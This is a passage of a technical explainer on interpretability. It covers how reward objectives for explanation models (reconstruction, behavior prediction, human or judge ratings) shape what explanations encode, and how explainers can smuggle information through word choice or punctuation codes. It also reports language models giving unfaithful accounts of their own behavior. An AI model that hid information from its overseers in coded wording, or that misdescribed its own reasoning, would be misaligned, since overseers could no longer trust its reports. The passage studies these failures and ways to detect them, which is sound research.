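# How the training objective of an explainer shapes what its explanations encode

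## Explainers and the objectives they are trained on

An explainer is a machine learning model trained to explain the internal states or behavior of a target model. The explainer and the target can be the same model, as when a chatbot gives reasons for its own answer. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model computes an activation, a vector of often several thousand numbers that carries forward what the model has computed about the text so far. People cannot read these vectors, so an explainer describes them, or the behavior that follows from them, in words.

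Explainers usually can't be trained to imitate correct explanations, because nobody can write down the correct explanation of an activation. Researchers instead give the explainer's text to a receiver, a person or model that uses or scores the explanation, and train the explainer on the resulting score. The explainer therefore learns to write whatever scores well with its receiver. Some receivers reconstruct the activation from the text, some predict the target model's next answer, and some only rate the text.

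Take an invented case. A user writes to a chat model: "I keep bleach and ammonia under the sink. Should I store them apart?" The model refuses to answer. Suppose its developers then try several hundred variations. They find that it refuses every message containing both words, even a crossword clue, and that it answers the same storage question once brand names replace the two words. Here are three explanations of the refusal:

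- The safety reason: "The model refused because the answer could help someone make a poisonous gas."
- The keyword rule: "The model refuses any message that contains both 'bleach' and 'ammonia', whatever the message is about."
- The state description: "A short household question naming bleach and ammonia has just ended, and an apology is about to begin."

The state description concerns a single activation, the one at the last token of the user's message. The other two concern the decision.

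### A general form

One formula covers most of the ways to score such texts. The explainer receives a source $s$, which may be an activation or a request together with the target's answer, and writes an explanation $z$. A receiver $R$, who already knows some context $c$, uses $z$ to produce something. A score $S$ compares the product with a quantity $t$, and a penalty keeps $z$ near ordinary language:

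$$\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,S(R(c,z),\,t)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the explainer with parameters $\phi$, which assigns a probability to every possible text, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference language model. The KL term measures how far $\pi_\phi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The objectives differ in their choices of $t$, $c$ and $R$.

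| Objective | Context $c$ | Product of the receiver | Quantity $t$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | none | a rebuilt activation | the original activation | minus the squared error |
| Behavior prediction | another input to the target model | a predicted output | the target's real output on that input | match or no match |
| Plausibility | the request and the answer | a person's rating | none | the rating |
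| Judged quality | the request and the answer | a judge model's rating | none | the rating |

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) is the closest precedent for this form. It treats explanation as communication. An explainer sends a message about a classifier's decision to a "layperson", and the message succeeds if the layperson arrives at the same output as the classifier, whether or not that output is correct. Treviso and Martins kept the layperson simple, usually a linear classifier, because they reasoned that a powerful receiver might do well even with bad explanations. The choice of receiver is thus part of the objective. If the receiver can make up for a vague text, training does not push the explainer to be clear.

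For reconstruction, $t$ is the activation itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one model to turn an activation $h$ into text and a second model to turn the text back into a vector $\hat h$. The reward is $-\|h-\hat h\|^2$, the negative squared distance between the two vectors. The state description should do well here, since an activation at that position would likely encode the topic, the tone and the coming apology. The keyword rule should do worse, since it describes messages that the user never sent.

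Behavior prediction reverses this ranking. The receiver gets a new message, such as the crossword clue "Bleach and ammonia, for example (8)", and must predict how the target model will respond. A receiver given the keyword rule correctly predicts a refusal, while one given the safety reason most likely predicts an answer, which is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies this score to a model's written reasoning. The receiver is a language model that sees the original question, the reasoning, the answer and a changed version of the question. The score is 1 if it names the target's answer to the changed version and 0 otherwise. If the receiver could guess correctly from the context $c$ alone, even an empty explanation would get full marks. Hase and Potts therefore run a second receiver that sees the original answer without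 the reasoning, and they give weight to whether the reasoning helped or misled the first receiver compared with the second.

When people rate plausibility, the formula no longer includes $t$. A person reads the request, the refusal and the explanation, and rates how convincing the explanation is. Since no one can rate every text that a training run produces, developers usually fit a reward model to a sample of human judgments and use its ratings instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model, which learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and outputs a single number for a whole response. The safety reason would probably win most such comparisons because it is the explanation people expect.

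A judge model can also supply the rating directly. Here too $t$ is missing, and Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that a reward model that reads only the prompt and the response therefore cannot check an explanation against the process that produced the answer. For the bleach question, its input contains a request, a refusal and a sensible reason, but none of the several hundred variations that expose the keyword rule.

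Activation oracles, which Anthropic describes as models that answer questions about activations, are a borderline case of the scheme because they need no receiver. They learn from examples where the right answer is known, so training compares $z$ directly with a reference text. In a second borderline case, $t$ has nothing to do with the target model. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains explanations that help people judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The receiver is a simulator fitted to real human decisions, and $t$ is the true origin of the text. The reward is $1+\log q$, with a floor at $-5$, where $q$ is the simulated probability that a reader decides correctly. Training subtracts a KL penalty and a length penalty from this reward. Applied to the bleach question, such an objective would favor "these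 two products give off a toxic gas when they mix", which helps the user decide where to put the bottles but contains no information about why the model refused.

### How an explainer learns from a score

Neural networks usually learn by differentiation. An algorithm computes how the error changes with each parameter, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Sampled text breaks this procedure because a language model picks each token at random from a list of probabilities, and a token is either "bleach" or some other word, with no intermediate values over which to take a derivative. Treviso and Martins avoided the problem by limiting messages to words selected from the input with a differentiable weighting, which rules out free sentences. Reinforcement learning allows them. It treats the explainer as a policy, meaning a distribution over possible outputs, and looks for the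 parameters that maximize the expected reward. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual formulation for mathematical reasoning, where the reward can simply be whether the final answer is correct. The training algorithm computes an estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient $g$ of the expected reward, then updates $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat g$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

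Policy gradients supply that estimate. The expected reward is a sum over all possible texts, $\sum_z \pi_\phi(z\mid s)\,r(z)$, and only the probabilities in it depend on the explainer's parameters. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the sum equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\,r(z)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z\mid s)\,\big].$$

An average over a handful of sampled texts approximates this expectation. The trainer samples explanations, scores each one, and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. This doesn't require the derivative of $r$, so the receiver can be a person, a piece of code or a model behind a paid interface. It is also why the two halves of a natural language autoencoder are trained differently. The error is differentiable in the reconstructor's parameters, so the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The parameters of the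 text-writing half affect the error only through which texts it samples, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning.

Raw scores make a noisy guide, because a score of 0.6 may be excellent for one activation and poor for another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model, compares each text with its siblings. The explainer writes a group of $G$ explanations for the same source, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

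$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four explanations of one activation with rewards of −0.50, −0.46, −0.44 and −0.40 get advantages of about −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39. Training makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely, and a cap on the size of each update keeps training stable. An older method, proximal policy optimization, estimates the comparison point with a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO does not need this second network. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 outputs per question, while Shu and colleagues sample eight explanations per text.

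GRPO compares each explanation only with the others in its group, so a fault they all share doesn't lower the advantage of any of them, and the best explanation in a poor group still gets a positive advantage. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an explanation also receives the same advantage. Suppose an explanation contains three accurate statements and one invented detail, and it reconstructs the activation better than the others in its group. The update then makes the invented detail more likely along with the accurate statements. Over many samples, the detail should stop being reinforced if other explanations do as well without it, but a single update can't distinguish it from the accurate statements.

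The KL penalty is the part of the objective that acts on wording. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty per token as approximately $\beta\,(\log\pi_\phi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where both probabilities are for the token just written. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, a token to which the explainer gives probability 0.5 and the reference model 0.001 incurs a penalty of about 0.25. In a text full of such tokens, the total penalty soon exceeds any reward the text can earn. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) lists several purposes for the term, including keeping the policy in the range where the learned reward is still valid and keeping its text coherent. The term has a larger role in reconstruction because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, their reconstruction error does not require the text to be readable or even related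 in meaning to the activation. They rely on the KL penalty and a supervised starting phase to keep the text in plain English.

However, the penalty depends on how probable a wording is under the reference model, not on whether it is true, and a fluent falsehood can be as probable as a fluent fact. The penalty may even slightly favor the false explanation. Language models' training data contains many refusals explained by danger and very few explained by a pair of keywords, so the safety reason probably incurs the smaller penalty.

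### The optimizer and the target

Knowing that an explainer was trained with reinforcement learning reveals very little about what its explanations contain, because the same procedure can optimize very different scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO to train the open models they release on reconstruction. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses a GRPO-style estimator for behavior prediction, rewarding a model when its description of its own behavior agrees with what it does.

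The same score can also be optimized in several ways. Hase and Potts usually start from a single sample of the model's reasoning. If the simulator fails with it, the model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator succeeds, and training then imitates the successful versions and suppresses the failed ones. In what they call an RL mode, the method draws many samples per question and uses the same score. Ferreira and colleagues optimize a reward model's rating in two ways, neither of which uses a policy gradient. Best-of-N sampling generates up to 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest rating, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Direct preference optimization fits the model to pairs of high-rated and low-rated responses.

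Reinforcement learning does not itself define what makes an explanation good, so "RL on explanation quality" normally means that a judge supplies the reward. The judge's instructions, inputs and blind spots then determine what counts as a good explanation.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness, the two properties that people most often confuse. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility depends on neither the model's correctness nor the explanation's faithfulness.

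An explanation can be plausible or accurate without being both. The safety reason is plausible but misdescribes the target model's behavior, since the model answers the same question when brand names replace the chemical names. The keyword rule describes that behavior correctly, but many readers would dismiss it as too stupid to be true. Pres and colleagues give a real example of a plausible but inaccurate explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but it complied with a request to argue that non-western thinkers should be ignored.

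An explanation can be faithful to how a model behaves or to how it works internally. The keyword rule is faithful to the model's behavior but may not describe its mechanism. The network might match the two words directly, or both words might feed an internal representation of poisonous gas that triggers the refusal. In the second case, the safety reason would contain some truth about the mechanism but still give wrong predictions about the crossword clue. Several hundred test messages cannot determine which mechanism the network uses. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Anyone who treats predictive tests of an explanation as evidence about mechanism relies on this assumption, which is easy to doubt.

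An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what drove the model. They also argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be measured indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

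Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. If the bleach model answered one in fifty of the messages that contained both words, the keyword rule would be false as stated but still the best available guide to which messages the model would refuse.

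## The difference between stating information and encoding it

A receiver can learn more from an explanation than its words mean. Suppose the explainer in the bleach example opens every account of a refusal with "The model" and every account of an answer with "This model". A receiver that trains alongside it will soon predict refusals from the first word, and the rest of the text will no longer affect the score. The text then encodes the refusal without stating it. In general, an explanation encodes information about a quantity $t$ when the explainer's choice of that text reveals more about $t$ than the text's ordinary meaning does.

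This definition is hard to apply to free text because nobody has a formula for ordinary meaning. It becomes exact when the explanation is just a few words copied from the input, and much of the early work on encoding is about such explanations.

### Rationales and a punctuation code

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A selector reads the whole review and marks a few words, the rationale. A predictor then receives only the marked words and predicts the reviewer's ratings. The selector is thus the explainer, the predictor is the receiver, and $t$ is the rating. No one tells the selector which words are correct. Both networks learn by reducing a single cost:

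$$\|\mathrm{pred}(z,x)-y\|^2\;+\;\lambda_1\|z\|\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i|z_i-z_{i-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ holds the true ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z_i$ is 1 if the selector marks word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty for every marked word, and the third adds a penalty each time a run of marked words starts or ends, which favors phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is interpretable, so apart from length and continuity, the objective rewards only accurate prediction.

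About 1,000 of the reviews had labels showing which sentences discuss which aspect of the beer. When the task was to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words that the best selector marked were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a baseline that used attention weights. But this only measures whether the selected words come from sentences on the right topic, so a full stop at the end of such a sentence would presumably count as correct.

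In an invented set of 1,000 reviews, 500 are positive and 500 are negative, and every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector marks a comma in each positive review and a full stop in each negative one. The predictor learns that a marked comma means positive and a marked full stop means negative, so it labels all 1,000 reviews correctly. But knowing that a review contains a comma doesn't help to predict its label, because every review contains one. The selector has already classified each review and uses its choice of punctuation mark to pass the label to the predictor.

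The training loss is lower for this arrangement than for one in which the selector marks real evidence. Suppose that a selector of the second kind marks a three-word phrase of praise or complaint, and that such phrases point to the right label in 90% of reviews. The predictor then minimizes its error by outputting 0.9 or 0.1, for an average squared error of $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$. If each marked word adds 0.01 to the loss, the total is 0.12 for this pair and 0.01 for the pair with the punctuation code. The continuity penalty is the same for both because each marks a single run. The length penalty, which is meant to keep rationales readable, increases the code's advantage.

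The comma rationale is accurate, since the review contains a comma and the predictor relied on it. It is also faithful to how the predictor works. Researchers valued this method partly because the predictor never sees the unmarked words, so they cannot influence it. But the selector sees all of them, and the rationale does not show which words the selector used to work out the label.

### Degeneration

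Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, named this failure degeneration and produced it in an experiment. They built a selector that predicts the label from the full review, then uses that prediction to choose which words to mark. When the selector marked a tenth of the words, the predictor reached 87.1% accuracy, close to the 87.6% of a classifier that reads the full review. Only 68.4% of the marked words matched human annotations, compared with 86.1% for their version of the original method. For a review that called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", the selector marked ". looks", "no" and "no".

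Their remedy adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the words the selector left unmarked. Training penalizes the selector unless the third network does worse than the predictor by a set margin. A comma code incurs this penalty because it leaves "gross" and "swamp water" unmarked, and the third network can predict the label from those words. With the penalty, agreement with the human annotations rose from 68.4% to 85.7%, and accuracy fell by only about one point. The penalty was less effective on a harder task, where every sentence concerned appearance and the selector could mark about eight words. The third network still predicted 73.6% of labels correctly from the unmarked words, down from 85.8% for a separate predictor without the penalty.

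The comma code is optimal in the toy example, but that doesn't explain how two networks would find it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) traces its origin to how the selector samples the data. Commas may be unrelated to sentiment across all reviews, so that $P(Y\mid Z)=P(Y)$, but still be related to it in the sample that a particular selector $g$ passes to the predictor, which therefore learns $P(Y\mid Z,g)$. If the selector marks commas slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor starts to treat a comma as weak evidence of positive sentiment. That rewards the selector for marking more commas in positive reviews, and the association grows. The paper includes an example, which it describes as cherry-picked, of a standard selector marking only "." in a positive review.

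Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on random tenths of reviews about aroma, from a selector with no incentive to be informative. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% when it received the same fragments, so the fragments contained little ordinary sentiment. I would be wrong to read all of the gap as a code, however:

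 the first predictor generalized poorly to new reviews, which suggests memorization, and the second had never met such fragments in training.

Their remedy trains an attacker, a network that looks for words in a negative review that the predictor will label positive, and vice versa. Against the comma code, the attacker would mark a comma in a negative review. The predictor then learns to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker marks, which makes the comma useless as a signal. Over nine settings on beer reviews this raised the overlap with human annotations every time, at most from an F1 score of 48.8 to 57.8. (F1 combines the share of marked words that are right with the share of right words that the selector marks.)

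### An evaluator that never meets the selector

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that the problem extends well beyond punctuation. It considers an explainer that is trained jointly with a predictor and penalized for each feature it marks. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as classes, the optimal explainer marks at most one feature, and the position of the mark is enough to identify the class. On images of handwritten digits, the existing method L2X marked one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

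To expose such codes, they built an evaluator called EVAL-X. During its training, a coin flip decides for each feature whether the evaluator sees it:

$$\max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

Here $r$ is the string of coin flips, and $m(x,r)$ is the input with the features chosen by those flips hidden. Because $r$ is independent of the image, the pattern of hidden features reveals nothing about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from the values it sees. It also learns to handle incomplete inputs, which a predictor trained on full inputs does not. Jethani and colleagues point out that retraining a new predictor on the selector's own choices would not work, because the new predictor would learn the code too.

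REAL-X applies the same idea to training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector then looks for the few features that help this predictor most. The selector can adapt to the predictor, but the predictor never adapts to the selector. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimization procedure with joint training. The results on digits were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
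|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (another joint method) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% accuracy is close to guessing. The four methods score similarly with their own predictors, and the comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training causes most of the difference.

Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The three joint methods scored about 73% to 75% with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. Like EVAL-X, the radiologists had never trained with a selector, so they served as independent receivers,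 and they could make little use of what the joint methods selected.

### A formal definition

The same work describes a second failure, which is harder to catch and can occur when one feature determines which others matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin level (a blood marker of heart injury) makes heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to mark, without marking troponin itself. The marked image is informative, but the choice of image also reveals the troponin result.

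Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both this case and the comma. They treat an explanation as a pair: the set $v$ of selected features and the values $u$ of those features. Let $E_v$ be 1 when the explainer selects exactly $v$. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known:

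$$q(y\mid x_v=u,\;E_v=1)\;\neq\;q(y\mid x_v=u)$$

The right side conditions only on the feature values, while the left side also conditions on the explainer having selected those features. For the comma code, the probability of a positive review is 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. An explainer that always selects the same features never encodes, even if those features are useless.

Puli and colleagues test evaluation methods on an example with three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c=1$, the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c=0$, it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. The explainer shows only the flip that the label copies. A reader who sees $a=1$ and knows nothing about the explainer should give $y=1$ a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if $c=1$) and 0.5 (if $c=0$). A reader who knows how the explainer chooses should give it 0.9, because the choice of $a$ reveals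 that $c=1$.

Any check based only on what an explanation leaves out fails on this example. The hidden flips, $c$ and the irrelevant one, don't help predict the label, so the explanation seems complete. Puli and colleagues prove that two existing evaluations, ROAR and FRESH, which they analyze as checks of this kind, give this explanation their best possible score. The third network of Yu and colleagues also uses only what an explanation leaves out, so it presumably wouldn't penalize this one either.

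EVAL-X does better, but it can still rank an encoding explanation above an honest one. Its best possible score always goes to an explanation that does not encode, a property that Puli and colleagues call weak detection. Strong detection requires every honest explanation to outscore every encoding one. Their own method, STRIPE-X, aims for this by subtracting a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=u)\big]$$

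The expectation measures how much information the selection adds to the values, and it is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. With natural logarithms and $\alpha=20$, the value they use in their experiments, the scores for the coin flips work out as follows:

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the flip that the label copies | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
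| only the flip that the label copies | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always $a$ | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always $c$ | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the explainer can show only one flip, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation higher. This matters because developers often limit the length of explanations to keep them readable. The same problem affects REAL-X, whose selector optimizes much the same score. When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to a single feature, it left out the controlling feature on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation. On a task with pictures of cats and dogs, where a color determined which picture set the label, it left out the color on every input.

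STRIPE-X is also limited because its proof shows only that some sufficiently large $\alpha$ separates a given pair of explanations, and because its penalty must come from learned models that can be wrong.

Encoding does not require joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to classify short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They also told it to list all the words on which it had based its selection. On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. A reader of this incomplete account would wrongly conclude that only the adjectives mattered. Llama 3's STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that marks encoding when the two labels are equally common,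 even though it had not been rewarded for passing a code to a receiver.

### What a receiver's score measures

For explanations in free text, the closest thing to a general result is a bound from information theory. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, wanted to maximize the mutual information between a source and a message. Mutual information is the amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about the source, $I(t;z)=H(t)-H(t\mid z)$, where $H$ is entropy. Computing it requires the true distribution $p(t\mid z)$, which is usually out of reach. A receiver supplies a guess $q(t\mid z)$ instead, and the KL divergence between the true distribution and any guess is never negative:

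$$\sum_t p(t\mid z)\log p(t\mid z)-\sum_t p(t\mid z)\log q(t\mid z)\;\ge\;0$$

Averaged over all messages, the first sum is $-H(t\mid z)$. Replacing it with the second sum can only lower the total, so

$$I(t;z)\;\ge\;H(t)+\mathbb{E}_{p(t,z)}\big[\log q(t\mid z)\big].$$

The data fix $H(t)$, so a higher score for the receiver raises the amount of information the message is guaranteed to carry. This bound is exact when the receiver's guess equals the true distribution. For the comma code, $H(t)$ is 1 bit and the predictor is always certain and right, so the second term is 0 and the rationale carries the full bit. The honest phrases are right 90% of the time and carry about 0.53 bits.

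Squared error is the special case where the receiver's guess is a Gaussian with fixed variance $\sigma^2$ around a reconstruction $\hat t(z)$. In that case, $\log q(t\mid z)$ equals $-\|t-\hat t(z)\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so reducing the reconstruction error raises the lower bound on the information the text carries about the activation.

Nothing in the derivation refers to the meaning of $z$. In one of Barber and Agakov's demonstrations, the message is the firing of seven on/off units, from which a decoder rebuilds small images of the digits 1 and 8. No unit means anything until the decoder learns to use it. Sentences can work the same way. If an explainer writes true sentences and we swap "about to refuse" with "about to answer" wherever either phrase occurs, every claim about refusals becomes false. But if the receiver reverses the swap before it reads, every prediction stays the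 same, and so does the bound.

A receiver that keeps learning can make that reverse swap, but a fixed one can't, so its score would drop. Joint training therefore doesn't determine what the words mean without some other constraint. In natural language autoencoders, the KL penalty and the supervised starting phase are meant to provide that constraint.

CycleGAN, an image translation system, learns to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. Its training requires the maps to look like real maps and the photograph rebuilt from each map to match the original. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed that the rebuilt photographs contained details that the maps did not appear to show, such as a pattern of black dots on a roof that the map drew in solid gray. The network that produced the maps had encoded these details in faint, fine-grained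 variations of color. Noise added to the map with a standard deviation of about 3 levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction. The requirement that maps look real kept them convincing to the eye, much as a KL penalty keeps text fluent, but it did not force them to show the encoded details visibly.

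### Two tests for a code

The text counterpart of the noise experiment is a rewrite test, in which someone paraphrases the explanation without changing its meaning and gives the new version to the same receiver. If the score collapses, the information was in the wording. The test would catch the opening example, because a paraphrase would not preserve the difference between "The model" and "This model".

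A rewrite test misses any code that a paraphrase preserves. If an explainer writes "French" whenever the source text is Spanish, a careful paraphrase will keep the word "French", and the receiver will still reconstruct Spanish text. The choice of which true facts to mention can also carry a code, and a good paraphrase keeps those facts. The test can also give false positives when the paraphrase loses a real detail or the receiver performs poorly on an unfamiliar style.

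A receiver swap, such as EVAL-X, keeps the explanation but replaces the receiver with one that never trained with the explainer. A new receiver would take "French" to mean French, and its score would fall. The new receiver must have learned from neither the explainer's outputs nor the old receiver. Otherwise it can learn the code, and the swap won't reveal it.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that even an independent receiver can recover the right label from words chosen without examining how the classifier reached its decision. They had a classifier label a movie review, then selected the words in the review most typical of that label across the training data. EVAL-X recovered the right label from ten such words 83.7% of the time and from a hundred words 92.4% of the time, almost equal to the classifier's own 92.5%. Any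 receiver can associate "wonderful" with praise, whether or not the word had anything to do with the classifier's decision. Swapping the receiver detects private codes, so it does not detect this public one.

A low score after a swap is also ambiguous, because the new receiver may be weaker or the explanations may differ too much from its training texts, as when Liu and colleagues tested a predictor trained on full reviews with fragments.

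Some false explanations pass both tests. Suppose an explainer writes "the user sounds upset" whenever the target model is about to apologize, even when the user who asks about bleach is calm. A paraphrase such as "the user seems distressed" keeps the claim. An independent receiver trained on many conversations in which apologies follow complaints will also predict an apology, so it will rebuild the activation or predict the refusal about as well as the original receiver did.

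## Reconstruction with a dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the simplest explainers trained on reconstruction. An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a short list of numbered features, each with a strength, rather than into sentences, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the list. In the general formula, the list is the explanation $z$, the decoder is the receiver, and $t$ is the activation. Every step is differentiable, so the encoder and decoder both learn by ordinary regression, without reinforcement learning. The features get their names afterwards, in a separate step with its own objectives.

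SAEs are based on the hypothesis that a language model stores each concept as a direction in activation space, and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap slightly. Only a few concepts matter for any one token, so a large enough dictionary of directions should need only a few entries to describe each activation.

### What the loss rewards

For an activation $h$, the SAE computes

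$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

Each row of $W_e$ is a detector for one feature. The encoder multiplies it with the activation, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature's strength $f_i$. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature's direction. The decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant. Training minimizes

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

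The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the strength of every active feature. Without the penalty, a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct every activation exactly, using features that don't correspond to anything in particular.

Suppose a concept has strength $x$ along a unit direction orthogonal to all the others, and the dictionary contains that direction. If the SAE assigns the concept strength $f$, this adds a reconstruction error of $(x-f)^2$ and a sparsity penalty of $\lambda f$ to the loss. Their sum is smallest at $f=x-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $x$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the best value for a concept of strength 1 is 0.8, which gives a loss of $0.04+0.32=0.36$, compared with 1 for leaving the concept out. For a concept of strength 0.15, the best value is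 zero, which gives a loss of 0.0225, compared with 0.06 for assigning its full strength.

If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $x$ above the threshold, then giving it a dictionary entry reduces the average loss by

$$p\,(x-\lambda/2)^2.$$

An entry is therefore worth more when its concept occurs more often or is stronger. A concept with strength 1 on 10% of tokens is worth 0.064, about 70 times more than a concept with strength 0.5 on 1% of tokens, which is worth 0.0009. The expression doesn't depend on what the target model does with the concept, so an SAE with room for one more entry would learn the first concept even if it only recorded the token's position in the text and the second triggered the refusal in the bleach example.

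*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. At layer 10, the activations vary most along one direction. A standard SAE reproduced this direction accurately and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from it. But replacing the activation's component along this direction with the component from an unrelated text, at every position after the first, barely changed the model's output distribution. The KL divergence was 0.01, the lowest of the 30 directions compared. An SAE trained partly to preserve the model's outputs reproduced the direction poorly at those positions and had only two features in the same cluster.

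### Feature absorption

In the beer-review rationales, a punctuation code incurred a smaller length penalty than phrases that showed the real evidence. A misleading dictionary can likewise incur a smaller sparsity penalty than an accurate one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied hierarchical concepts, where one always implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so an accurate dictionary needs two active features for it, "starts with S" and "short". An SAE can use only one if it adds the S direction to the "short" feature and stops the S feature from firing on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

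They proved that the loss favors it. Let $u_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $u_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The detectors are $u_1-\delta u_2$ and $u_2$, and the decoder directions are $u_1$ and $u_2+\delta u_1$. For the word "short", the activation is $u_1+u_2$, so the two features have strengths $1-\delta$ and $1$. The decoder returns

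$$(1-\delta)u_1+(u_2+\delta u_1)=u_1+u_2,$$

which is exactly right for every $\delta$. Other words that start with S give strengths 1 and 0, and the decoder gets these right too. The total strength, however, averages

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10},$$

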